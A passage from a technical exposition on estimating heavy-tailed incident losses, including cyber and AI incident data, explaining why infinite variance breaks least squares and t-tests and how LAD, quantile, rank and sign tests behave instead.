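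The fit has two parameters to estimate, so it needs more data than the Hill estimator. Maximum likelihood also gives every exceedance the same weight, so the fitted curve may match the many moderate exceedances but miss the few largest.

### Stability across thresholds

All these estimates depend on the threshold at which the tail is assumed to start. The table shows how the Hill estimate for the 20 months changes with that threshold.

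| Threshold ($ million) | Losses above it | α̂ | α̂ without the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.46 | 2.47 |

Analysts look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate hardly changes, as it does here between 2 and 4. Above 4 it falls, because fewer moderate losses are left to offset the loss of 400. The apparent stability is due to the one month with that loss. Without that month, the estimate keeps rising as the threshold rises, which is typical of a tail lighter than a power law.

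A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that may not follow the pattern of the tail. If the threshold is high, the estimate is imprecise because the variance of α̂ is roughly α²/k, where k is the small number of losses above the threshold. Software can choose a threshold that balances these problems, but different methods can give very different results. When Eling and colleagues applied two automatic methods to the number of accounts affected by negligent cyber incidents, one selected 2,055 incidents and gave an α of 0.38, while the other selected 27 and gave 0.74.

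Fitting a Pareto law to all the data is worse. Peters and colleagues did this for cyber losses in each economic sector, starting from the smallest loss. In the information sector, the smallest loss was $1 and maximum likelihood gave an α of 0.09. At that value, a loss ten times as large would be only 1.2 times as rare. The estimate mostly reflects the gap between $1 and typical losses, which had a median near $38,000.

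### The largest loss as a share of the total

Another check needs no threshold:

R = largest loss / sum of all losses

In the 20 months, the largest loss is 400 out of a total of 468, so R, its share of the total, is about 85%. If losses followed an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, R would average about 18% for 20 losses. As losses accumulate, R shrinks towards zero if the mean is finite, but not if α is below 1. To check the variance, the analyst calculates the same share using squared losses. That share shrinks towards zero only if the variance is finite, and in the 20 months it is 99.8%.

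Summary figures from Peters and colleagues imply that the largest loss can make up a large share of the total even in much longer records. The largest of the information sector's 668 losses was $5 billion, about 62% of the sector's total. In education, the largest of 146 losses made up about 17%.

The share is easy to explain, but no fixed cut-off separates finite from infinite variance. A single recording error or a small sample from a distribution with finite but very large variance can also produce a large R.

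### Lognormal losses

The lognormal distribution is the one most commonly mistaken for a distribution with infinite variance. A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Lognormal losses always have finite variance, and their survival plot curves downwards. But if the logarithms are widely spread, the plot bends so slowly that it can look straight.

Suppose losses are lognormal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2. In an enormous sample, the Hill estimate would be about 1.2 for the top 5% of losses, 1.5 for the top 1% and 1.8 for the top 0.1%. It would exceed 2 only for roughly the top 0.01%. If an analyst had 1,000 losses and used the top 50, the 95% interval would typically run from about 0.9 to 1.5, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the variance is infinite.

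A Hill estimate that keeps rising with the threshold suggests this mistake. A more formal check is to fit both distributions to the same exceedances and compare their likelihoods, but with only a few dozen exceedances the likelihoods are often too close to tell the distributions apart. The practical difference is then small, because the standard deviation of this lognormal is about 7.3 times its mean, and a small sample will usually miss the huge losses that make the standard deviation so large.

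### Cyber and marine losses

Records of cyber crime and insurance claims contain far more loss amounts than records of AI incidents. Eling and colleagues analysed two commercial databases of monetary losses, Advisen and SAS, and concluded that cyber losses have infinite mean and variance in most cases. Infinite variance is well supported, since every 95% interval they report for α lies entirely below 2. An infinite mean is less certain, because six of their eight intervals included 1 when they measured severity in money and used the rank-size line. Counts of breached records and affected accounts had heavier tails, with estimates of α between 0.38 and 0.82.

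Their Advisen data include a financial loss for only 2,476 of 53,317 malicious incidents. If the largest losses are the most likely to become public, the tail will look heavier than it is.

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied 60,985 losses from complaints to the French Gendarmerie and checked the amounts above €40,000 by hand. They modelled smaller losses as lognormal and larger ones as generalised Pareto, and their algorithm placed the boundary at about €10,000. Their estimate of the tail index α was 1.24, which means a finite mean and an infinite variance.

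However, the finite mean depends on their method. With the same threshold, maximum likelihood gave an α of about 1.02 and the Hill estimator about 1.04. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own figure of 1.24 because the other two fits exaggerate the chance of the very largest losses. They also say that 1.24 lies within the 95% interval of the Hill estimate, but the interval they print is at least ten times as wide as their formula implies. The correct interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.1 and excludes 1.24.

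Large claims in marine liability insurance, which covers harm that ships cause to others, have an extreme value index between 0.8 and 1.1, according to Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. This corresponds to an α between about 0.9 and 1.25, so the variance is infinite and the mean may be too.

| Losses in money | Estimate of α | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
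| Malicious cyber incidents, Advisen | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, Advisen | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Malicious cyber incidents, SAS | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, SAS | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| French complaints, the study's own method | 1.24 | 1.21 to 1.26 |
| French complaints, maximum likelihood | 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Marine liability claims | 0.9 to 1.25 | not given |

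For comparison, Dacorogna and colleagues give typical tail indices of 1.2 to 2 for windstorms, floods and pandemics, about 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes, and 2 to 4 for financial risks. An analyst with little data on AI losses has good reason to expect infinite variance where the harm resembles a cyber loss. These figures are a much weaker guide for other harms, such as injuries in robotaxi crashes.

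### AI incidents

AI incident databases seldom record loss amounts, so the closest substitute for a tail estimate of losses is one for the number of news reports per incident. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had 4.87 reports and the largest had 151. The upper end of the survival plot is roughly straight, and they give its exponent as 2.53.

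Zhang and colleagues print the exponent 2.53 beside a survival plot but do not say whether it describes the survival share or the density, which is the share of incidents with exactly x reports. If it describes the survival share, α is 2.53 and the variance is finite. If it describes the density, the survival share falls as x to the power −1.53, so α is 1.53 and the variance is infinite.

Their other figures support the density reading. About 3.5% of the incidents have more than 20 reports. If α were 2.53 from 20 reports up to the maximum of 151, the standard deviation would be below the 8.99 they report, whereas an α of 1.53 fits. This check assumes that the power law starts at around 20 reports, and they don't say where it starts.

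The maximum may be a product of the method. To find reports of the same incident, the researchers compared each report with the 150 most similar ones, using two measures of similarity, so the largest group, with 151 reports, looks like one report and its 150 nearest matches. They also required every pair of reports in a group to match. When they tried a looser rule that joined reports through chains of matches, it grouped more than 260,000 reports as a single incident.

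Whichever reading is right, the exponent measures news coverage, not harm. A chatbot's embarrassing answer can attract more reports than a costly software failure, so the exponent is not a substitute for the tail index of losses.

Trout and colleagues argue that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. Besides the wrongful death suits, they cite a solar company that sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They also point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many companies at once.

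The shared defect is the best argument for a heavy tail because it shows how one fault could produce a huge loss. The growing size of the largest cases is weaker evidence, because the largest of n losses grows roughly as n to the power 1/α even if the tail never changes. According to the same group's index, incidents involving the most advanced AI systems doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, a fourfold rise. That rise alone would make the largest loss about 2.5 times as large if α stayed at 1.5, and nearly six times as large if α stayed at 0.8.

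To show that the tail has become heavier, researchers would have to compare estimates of α from an earlier and a later period. Eling and colleagues did this for cyber losses by splitting each period into several blocks, estimating α in each block, and testing whether the average α differed between the periods. Trout and colleagues do not estimate α. They say only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the largest risks, which is plausible but which no one has measured.

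### Bounded losses

One objection applies to all of this evidence: real losses have a limit, so their variance must be finite. If a Pareto law holds up to a largest possible loss T, the chance of exceeding x becomes

P(X > x) = [(m/x)^α − (m/T)^α] / [1 − (m/T)^α]

Statisticians call a tail truncated when losses cannot exceed an upper limit T. The survival plot then bends sharply downwards near T. Albrecher and Beirlant show this in German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of all buildings. Their plot is straight at first but bends among the 15 worst years, and they estimate the upper limit at 0.28% of building value.

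Losses can also thin out gradually. Insurers inspect their largest claims more closely, for example, which may reduce what they pay. A tempered tail describes this by multiplying the power law by a factor that shrinks exponentially:

P(X > x) = c·x^(−α)·e^(−βx)

Both kinds of tail have a finite variance, but this may not be visible in a sample. For example, a Pareto law with α = 1.5, a smallest loss of $1 million and a limit of $1 trillion has a standard deviation of about $55 million. In a typical sample of 1,000 losses, however, the largest is only about $128 million, and losses up to that size contribute about 1% of the expected squared loss. Half comes from losses above roughly $250 billion, which occur about once in 140 million losses.

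The sample variance will therefore almost always be far too small, and it will jump with each new record loss, just as it would if losses had no limit. So the finite variance doesn't make a t-test reliable on a realistic number of months.

A limit helps when it is low enough for many losses to reach it. If the limit in this example were $10 million, about 32 of every 1,000 losses from the unlimited distribution would exceed it, and we could see from the sample where the tail ends. Insurance policies often have limits this low, but they restrict only what the insurer pays, and the harm can be greater. As with severity ratings, a test on capped payments can be sound and still not account for the largest losses.

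## What infinite variance does to least squares and the t-test

In the 20-month example, average losses were $42 million higher after the alarm than without it. The squared errors from the regression add up to about 140,611, so s² is about 7,812. The alarm was on for half the months, so Σ(x − x̄)² is 5 and the standard error is √(7,812/5), or about $39.5 million. The t-statistic is 42/39.5, or 1.06, which is below the critical value of 2.10.

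Two changes to the data show how much this result depends on the $400 million month:

| Data | Slope ($ million) | Standard error ($ million) | t | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +42.0 | 39.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Without the $400 million month | +2.49 | 1.16 | 2.14 | 2.11 |
| $400 million month swapped with the $5 million month that followed no alarm | −37.0 | 39.8 | −0.93 | 2.10 |

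Deleting the worst loss that followed the alarm makes the alarm barely statistically significant. Including that $400 million loss makes the slope 17 times as large but the standard error 34 times as large, so the t-statistic falls by about half. The last row has the same 20 losses with two of them swapped, and the alarm now seems to predict much smaller losses.

When losses have infinite variance, the least-squares slope estimate improves much more slowly than usual as data are added, and the t-statistic does not approach its textbook distribution, however large the sample.

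### Why the central limit theorem fails

The t-test relies on the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent errors with finite variance is approximately normal. The error in the estimated slope is a weighted sum of this kind:

b̂ − b = Σ(x − x̄)·u / Σ(x − x̄)²

When the errors have finite variance, their sum over n months typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. The largest error grows more slowly than √n, so in a large sample no single month has much effect on the sum.

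Under the Pareto law, the largest of n losses is roughly the size that one loss in n exceeds. Setting n·(m/x)^α equal to 1 gives

x = m·n^(1/α)

With 10,000 losses and a smallest loss of $1 million, the largest loss is typically about $22 million at α = 3, well below $100 million (√n times the smallest loss). At α = 1.5 the largest loss is typically about $464 million, and a sum that contains such a loss can't stay within about $100 million of its expected value.

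The other losses don't restore the normal distribution. If we count only losses up to some size T, the average squared loss is roughly

α/(2 − α) · m^α · T^(2−α)

When T is the size of the largest loss, m·n^(1/α), the n squared losses add up to a constant times n^(2/α), and the square root of that total is proportional to n^(1/α). The sum of the losses therefore deviates from its expected value by an amount that grows like n^(1/α), and a few of the largest losses account for much of that deviation however long the record is.

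The sum, rescaled by n^(1/α), approaches a stable distribution. A distribution is stable if adding independent draws from it changes the location and scale but not the shape. The normal distribution is the stable distribution with index 2. Stable distributions with an index below 2 have power-law tails and can be lopsided. Egger, Ji and Wang (2026) explain in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* that, under the generalised central limit theorem, the limit has index α when α is between 1 and 2, and index 2 when the variance is finite.

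Monthly losses may not be independent, because one bad month can lead to another. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) proves a stable limit for data that depend on their own past. The result allows extreme values to cluster, as long as long clusters are rare and the dependence fades with time.

### How much data it takes

For an alarm that is either on or off, Σ(x − x̄)² grows in proportion to n. The numerator of the slope's error grows like n^(1/α), so the error itself shrinks like

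n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α))

To halve the error, an analyst needs 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data:

| Tail index α | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Starting from 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 80 months |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 160 months |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1,280 months, or 107 years |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times | 40,960 months, or 3,413 years |

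The amount of data needed to halve the error is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. For the French cybercrime losses, one method gave an α of 1.24 and another gave 1.02. Halving the error takes about 36 times as much data if α is 1.24 and about two quadrillion times as much if it is 1.02, so in practice the estimate never improves at 1.02.

These rates assume an indicator that is not heavy-tailed, such as an alarm or a count that stays within a narrow range. A heavy-tailed indicator changes them, because a few extreme readings can make Σ(x − x̄)² grow faster than n. *Asymptotic distribution of linear unbiased estimators* (Kurz-Kim, Rachev and Samorodnitsky, 2005) derives the rates for indicators and errors whose tail indices may differ.

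When α is below 1, more data makes the estimate worse. At α = 0.8, the exponent −(1 − 1/α) is +0.25, so with 16 times as many months, the typical gap between the "on" and "off" averages doubles, even if the alarm predicts nothing. Neither group has a finite mean, so there is no true gap for the estimate to approach.

### What happens to the t-statistic

Infinite variance affects the standard error too. The sum of the squared errors grows like n^(2/α), so their average, s², grows like n^(2/α − 1) instead of converging. At α = 1.5, s² roughly doubles each time the data increase eightfold. The standard error is s divided by √Σ(x − x̄)², which grows like √n, so the standard error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), the same rate as the error in the slope. When the alarm is useless, the t-statistic therefore stays roughly the right size as n grows, but it does not follow the t distribution.

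Egger and colleagues proved similar results for a regression with bounded predictors and an outcome whose extreme values are all high, as in a regression of losses on an alarm. They applied the regression to sales, migration and investment between countries. With a bootstrap that allows for infinite variance, the confidence intervals were about 2.3 to 2.7 times as wide as the usual ones, and some standard predictors of trade were no longer significant.

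The t-statistic's actual distribution comes from an older result about sums divided by a measure of their own size. For independent observations X with mean zero, the self-normalised sum is

T = ΣX / √ΣX²

In large samples, the self-normalized sum T is almost the same as the t-statistic for testing whether the mean is zero. Logan, Mallows and colleagues (1973) showed in *Limit Distributions of Self-normalized Sums* that T still has a limiting distribution when the variance is infinite. That distribution depends on the tail index α and on how the extreme values divide between the positive and negative tails. It is symmetric around zero if the two tails are equally heavy and asymmetric otherwise.

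Giné, Götze and Mason proved an earlier conjecture that the t-statistic approaches a normal distribution only if ordinary rescaled sums of the data do too, according to *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes* (2007). With a power-law tail and α below 2, the t-statistic therefore does not approach a normal distribution, however much data there is.

If one observation is far larger in absolute value than the rest, ΣX is close to that observation and √ΣX² is close to its absolute value, so their ratio T is close to +1 or −1. In *A Note on the Coefficient of Determination in Models with Infinite Variance*, Kurz-Kim and Loretan note that the density of the t-statistic has peaks at these two values.

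### Why a bigger disaster is weaker evidence

Least squares behaves the same way when the alarm is on for half the months. Suppose that each group has k months, one month after an alarm has a loss of M, and all other losses are negligible. Then:

1. The slope is M/k, because the "on" average is M/k and the "off" average is zero.
2. The squared errors add up to M²(1 − 1/k). Dividing by 2k − 2 gives s² = M²/(2k).
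3. Each reading of the alarm is ½ away from the average reading, so Σ(x − x̄)² = 2k/4 = k/2.
4. The standard error is √[M²/(2k) ÷ k/2] = M/k, the same as the slope.

So t = 1 for any M and k. If the loss had followed a month with the alarm off, t would be −1.

The next table shows what happens in the 20-month example if only the largest loss changes:

| Largest loss after the alarm ($ million) | Slope ($ million) | t |
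|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.14 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 42.0 | 1.06 |
| 4,000 | 402.0 | 1.01 |

When the largest loss is $12 million or $20 million, the alarm's estimated effect is significant at the 5% level. When the largest loss is greater, the estimate rises but is no longer significant, because its standard error rises proportionally more. This is reasonable, since a single disaster would fall after an alarm half the time by chance. But it also means that the test has almost no power in the cases that matter most. Even if the alarm does predict rare disasters, the analyst can expect a t-statistic of at most about 1 when the record contains only one disaster.

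### Why R-squared is unreliable

Analysts often judge an indicator by R-squared, the share of the outcome's squared variation that the regression accounts for. In the example, R-squared is about 6%, but it rises to about 21% without the $400 million month. With finite variance, R-squared approaches a fixed number as the data grow, so it measures a lasting property of the indicator.

Kurz-Kim and Loretan show that R-squared stays random even with unlimited data when the indicator and the error both have symmetric stable distributions with the same α below 2. Its value depends on whether the few largest squared values come from the indicator or from the error, and its density is highest near 0 and 1. If α is 1.5 and the median R-squared is 0.5, their formula implies that about 7% of very large samples have an R-squared below 0.1 and another 7% have one above 0.9. Two analysts with separate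 records of the same process could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much the indicator explains.

If the error has a heavier tail than the indicator, R-squared falls to zero as the sample size n grows, even when the slope is not zero. This happens with an alarm because its readings are only 0 and 1. The variation the alarm explains grows like n, while the total squared variation grows like n^(2/α). At α = 1.5, R-squared therefore roughly halves each time the data increase eightfold. When losses have infinite variance, a low R-squared is thus no evidence that an alarm is useless.

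### How often the usual test finds an effect that isn't there

Frederiksen and colleagues measured false rejection rates for the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to check whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate. The analyst gives each forecast a penalty for its error, subtracts one method's penalty from the other's in each period, and tests whether the mean difference is zero. The standard error allows for correlation between nearby periods. A safety analyst could use the test to check whether loss forecasts that include the alarm are more accurate than those that ignore it.

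The researchers simulated the differences directly:

X(t) = 0.5·X(t−1) + Z(t)

The noise Z came from a stable distribution with mean zero, so the two methods were equally accurate and every rejection was a false positive. The noise was symmetric in one version and skewed in the other, with 90% of the extreme values positive. Each setting had 10,000 simulations at the 5% level, with samples of 1,000 to 100,000 observations. The simulations also tested subsampling, which takes its critical values from shorter stretches of the same data.

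With skewed noise, the false rejection rates were:

| α | Diebold–Mariano, n = 1,000 | Diebold–Mariano, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

At α = 1.1, the standard test gave a false positive about 71% of the time, and using a hundred times as much data barely changed that rate. Subsampling did much better, but at α = 1.1 it was still wrong half the time with 1,000 observations, far more than most incident records contain.

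With symmetric noise, both tests had false rejection rates close to the stated level. The standard test's rate was between 3.0% and 7.6% in every setting, and subsampling's was between 3.7% and 7.3%. Infinite variance alone therefore had little effect on the rate. Most of the distortion came from infinite variance combined with skewness.

Skewness distorts the t-statistic because most samples contain too few of the rare, very large values. If the true mean is zero and the extreme values are mostly positive, a few of these values offset many moderately negative ones. Having too few of them pulls the sample average below zero and makes the standard error too small, so the t-statistic is negative and often large in magnitude. For independent observations with this degree of skewness, a formula in the study gives an average limiting t-statistic of about −0.6 for α = 1.5 and about −4.7 for α =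 1.1. With balanced tails, the average is 0 and the variance is 1, as in the normal distribution, which helps explain why the usual critical values work fairly well there.

Frederiksen and colleagues found that when α was below 1 and the noise was symmetric, the standard test rejected less than 5% of the time. At α = 0.8, it rejected 3.1% of the time with 1,000 observations and 2.4% with 10,000. The hypothesis of a zero mean is false here because no mean exists, but the test can't detect this because the t-statistic doesn't grow with the sample size. An insignificant result may therefore mean that the analyst has tested a mean that doesn't exist.

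They then compared ten methods for forecasting currency risk over 6,333 days between 2000 and 2025. Each method predicted a level that the daily return on the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar should fall below on 5% of days. By the standard test, one version of GARCH, a model that forecasts volatility from past returns, did better than the other nine methods.

Allowing for the heavy tails changes three of those nine results. The differences in penalty between the winning model and a simple method based on the previous 500 days had an α of about 1.5, and about 86% of the extreme differences went against the simple method. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for this pair was 3.76, above the usual critical value of 1.96. The subsampling test used a slightly different statistic, which came to 5.23. This fell between the critical values of −2.09 and 6.29, so the test did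 not reject equal accuracy. It also did not reject equal accuracy for the methods based on 125 and 250 days, although the 125-day statistic of 3.42 was close to its critical value of 3.61. The 26 years of daily data are therefore too few to show that the simple methods are worse than the model, but the study doesn't show that they are as good.

### What this means for an alarm

Incident losses are extremely skewed, because a month can go far worse than average but not far better. This skew fully distorts a t-test of whether mean monthly losses equal a budgeted amount. It affects a test of the slope differently, because the regression multiplies each month's error by the alarm's deviation from its average.

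Suppose that the alarm is useless and is on a fraction q of the time. Each month contributes a score, (x − q)·u, to the numerator of the slope's error. When the alarm is on, the score is (1 − q)·u, so a very large loss pushes the slope up. When it is off, the score is −q·u, and a very large loss pushes the slope down. If the chance that u exceeds a large value z is c·z^(−α), then

P(score > z) = q·(1 − q)^α·c·z^(−α)

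P(score < −z) = (1 − q)·q^α·c·z^(−α)

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the right tail's share of the extreme scores:

share = (1 − q)^(α−1) / [(1 − q)^(α−1) + q^(α−1)]

If the alarm is on half the time, the share is 50% at every α. The losses are just as skewed, but the scores are balanced, so the false rejection rate should stay near 5%, as in the simulations with symmetric noise. The main harm from infinite variance is then a loss of power.

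Alarms are usually on less than half the time, because an alarm that is on every other month is not much use. The table gives the right tail's share for rarer alarms and the average t-statistic that Frederiksen and colleagues' formula implies for independent months in very large samples:

| Alarm on | Share at α = 1.2 | Average t at α = 1.2 | Share at α = 1.5 | Average t at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
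| 50% of months | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 57% | −0.37 | 67% | −0.25 |
| 10% | 61% | −0.59 | 75% | −0.38 |
| 1% | 71% | −1.17 | 91% | −0.62 |

At α = 1.5, an alarm that is on 1% of the time produces about the same skewness as in the simulations, so a false rejection rate of roughly 16% is likely even in very large samples. For an alarm that is on 10% of the time, the rate should be between 5% and 16%. The 71% rate doesn't carry over to alarms, because an alarm would have to be on in only one month out of about 3.5 billion to give the right tail a 90% share at α = 1.1.

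These figures apply to a t-statistic that uses the heteroskedasticity-robust standard error, which allows errors to be larger in some months than in others. This standard error replaces s²·Σ(x − x̄)² with Σ(x − x̄)²·û², where û is each month's estimated error, so the t-statistic is a self-normalised sum of the scores. The average t is negative because the few months after an alarm usually include no extreme loss, and their average loss and the standard error are then both too low. A useless alarm therefore seems to predict smaller losses more often than larger ones.

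The ordinary standard error can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose that the alarm is on for n₁ of n months and off for n₀, and that one huge loss follows an alarm. If all other losses are negligible, then

t = √[n₀(n − 2) / (n(n₁ − 1))]

If the alarm is useless, the huge loss is equally likely to fall in any month. With 20 months of data and a critical value of 2.10, the results are:

| Months with the alarm on | Chance that the huge loss follows an alarm | t if it does | False rejection rate |
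|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4.02 | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.77 | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.19 | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.84 | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |

A single disaster makes a useless alarm look significant 20% of the time if the alarm is on in four months, but never if it is on in five, because t then stays below the critical value even when the disaster follows an alarm. The robust standard error avoids this particular false positive, since t would be only about 1.15 with four alarm months and 1.41 with two.

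An indicator that counts near misses can cause the same problems as a rare alarm. If most months have one or two near misses and a few have 30, those few months have most of the influence on the slope because their counts are far from the average, so one large loss after any of them can determine the result.

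## Tests that limit the influence of extreme events

A single month with an extreme loss or an extreme indicator reading can dominate a least-squares slope. Some robust methods limit the influence of extreme losses, others limit the influence of extreme readings, and a few limit both.

The difference is easiest to see in the equation that each method solves. Let u be the residual, the gap between a month's loss and the line, and measure x from its average. Least squares chooses the line that makes Σ x·u equal to zero. Most of the alternatives solve

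Σ g(x)·ψ(u) = 0

The function ψ sets how much a loss influences the fitted line, and g sets how much the month's indicator reading multiplies that influence. In least squares, ψ(u) = u and g(x) = x, so both are unbounded.

### Least absolute deviations

Least absolute deviations, or LAD, chooses a and b to minimise

Σ |y(t) − a − b·x(t−1)|

Here ψ(u) is only the sign of u, +1 for a loss above the line and −1 for a loss below it, and g(x) is still x. The line balances the pluses against the minuses, so the target quantity is the median loss at each reading of the indicator.

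In the 20-month example, the median loss is $2 million without the alarm and $4.5 million after it, so the LAD slope is $2.5 million. The $400 million loss lies $395.5 million above the fitted line and the $5 million loss lies $0.5 million above it. Both losses have the same influence on the line under LAD, whereas under least squares the larger one would have 791 times as much influence as the smaller.

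LAD needs no finite variance or even a finite mean. When the errors are independent and share one distribution, the standard error of the slope in a large sample is

SE = 1 / [2·f(0)·√Σ(x − x̄)²]

where f(0) is the density of the errors at their median. Precision depends on how tightly losses cluster around the median, and the tail doesn't enter the formula. Hallin, Swan and colleagues (2012), in *One-Step R-Estimation in Linear Models with Stable Errors*, point out that LAD's error shrinks like n^(−1/2) at every tail index. Four times as much data therefore halves it, whereas least squares needs 2,048 times as much at α = 1.1. The result requires the indicator's average squared deviation to settle at a finite, positive value, which it does for an alarm that is on in a steady share of months.

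Least absolute deviation (LAD) estimation can be much more accurate than least squares when errors are heavy-tailed. Van Zyl (2012), in *A weighted least squares procedure to approximate least absolute deviation estimation*, simulated series of 250 values in which each value depended on the one before. When that dependence was moderate and α was 1.5, the mean squared error of the estimated intercept was 0.257 for least squares and 0.011 for LAD. At α = 1.1, the figures were 7,455 and 0.012. With normal errors, least squares was slightly better.

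As a shortcut, Van Zyl also proposes running least squares, giving each observation a weight that shrinks exponentially with its residual, and refitting with those weights. This assumes symmetric errors, but incident losses are highly skewed. In the 20-month example, the first fit estimates the typical alarm-month loss at $44.4 million, so the loss nearest to that figure, $12 million, gets almost all the weight among the alarm months. The second fit gives $11.9 million, far above the median of $4.5 million.

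LAD also fails when most months have no loss. The median loss is then zero both with and without the alarm, even if the chance of a loss is 20% with the alarm and 10% without it.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression applies the same idea to other points of the distribution. To estimate the loss that a share τ of months stay below, it minimises the sum of

ρ(u) = τ·u when u is positive, and (τ − 1)·u when u is negative

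Quantile regression at τ = 0.9 fits the line that minimizes the total weighted distance to the losses, with a weight of 0.9 for losses above the line and 0.1 for losses below it. About 90% of losses therefore fall below the line. If a loss is already above the line, making it larger doesn't change the fit. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, and the method is least absolute deviations (LAD) regression.

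Estimating a high quantile takes a lot of data, though it seems like a good compromise for someone worried about severe incidents. In the 20-month example, the 80th percentile lies between $8 million and $12 million after the alarm and between $3 million and $4 million without it. The 90th percentile after the alarm could be anywhere from $12 million to $400 million, because every value in that range fits the ten months equally well. The slope at τ = 0.9 therefore lies between $7 million and $396 million.

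Longer records help only slowly. For n losses from a Pareto law, the standard error of the quantile that a share p of losses exceed, relative to the quantile itself, is roughly

√[(1 − p)/(n·p)] / α

With ten years of independent monthly losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the standard error of the estimated median is 6% of the median's true value. The corresponding figures are 18% for the 90th percentile and 61% for the 99th.

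The model in *Predictive Quantile Regression with Persistent Covariates* (Lee, 2012) allows losses with infinite variance, because its only moment condition is that the quantile is correctly specified. Lee proves the large-sample results only for finite variance, but the test also behaved well in simulations with infinite variance. The paper mainly addresses persistent indicators, which drift slowly from month to month. If shocks to the outcome also move such an indicator, the ordinary quantile test can too often find predictive power where there is none. This problem is worse at extreme quantiles when extreme shocks to the outcome and the indicator tend to occur together.

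### Ranks

Rank tests replace each loss with its position in the ordering. For an alarm, the usual statistic is the Mann–Whitney U. The analyst pairs every month that followed an alarm with every month that didn't, and counts the pairs in which the alarm month had the larger loss, with ties counting as half. The 20 months give 10 × 10 = 100 pairs:

| Loss after an alarm ($ million) | Pairs won, out of 10 |
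|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 7 each |
| 4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 6, 8, 12 and 400 | 10 each |

The total is U = 78. If the alarm were useless and the months independent, U would average 50 with a standard deviation of about 13.1 after allowing for ties. So z = 28/13.1, or about 2.1, and p is about 0.03. The t-test on the same data gave t = 1.06.

U would still be 78 if the $400 million loss were $13 million, or even $6 million, because any loss above $5 million exceeds the losses in all ten months without an alarm. The test does not require losses to have finite moments. It estimates the chance that a random month after an alarm has a larger loss than a random month without one, and here the estimate is 78%.

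For an indicator with many values, the rank statistic becomes

S = Σ J(R/(n + 1))·x

where R is the rank of the month's loss and J is a score function that the analyst chooses. With J(v) = v, this is equivalent to U when x is an alarm. Hallin and colleagues derive scores suited to stable distributions and use them to improve on LAD. The scores designed for α = 1.4 give more precise estimates than LAD at every α between 1 and 2.

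Those scores give the highest ranks less weight than moderately high ones. This makes sense under their model, where the indicator shifts every loss by the same amount. A shift of $2 million is noticeable among losses of $3 million but almost undetectable in a loss of $400 million. But if the indicator affects only the chance of a disaster, the scores give less weight to the months in which the effect appears.

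### Signs

Sign tests use the sign of each value and ignore its size. Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, consider an outcome whose median is zero when the indicator is useless. They count the months in which the outcome has the same sign as the previous indicator reading minus the median of readings so far. If the indicator is useless, each month has a one-half chance of a match, so the count over n months follows a binomial distribution. This result is exact in samples of any size, even if the errors have infinite variance.

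Monthly losses don't have a median of zero, so the analyst has to subtract a typical loss from each one, preferably a figure fixed from earlier records, because estimating it from the months being tested makes the test only approximate. If the typical loss is $3.5 million in the 20-month example, six losses after an alarm are above it and eight losses without an alarm are below it, so the signs agree in 14 of the 20 months. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the rank test gives, because the sign test counts a loss of $4 million the same as a loss of $12 million.

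With heavier tails and more data, a sign test can detect an effect far more often than a test based on averages. Campbell and Dufour simulated samples of 100 observations in which the shocks to both the indicator and the outcome came from a Cauchy distribution, which has α = 1. At the larger of two effect sizes, a t-test at the 5% level detected the effect 29% of the time, and the sign test detected it 78% of the time.

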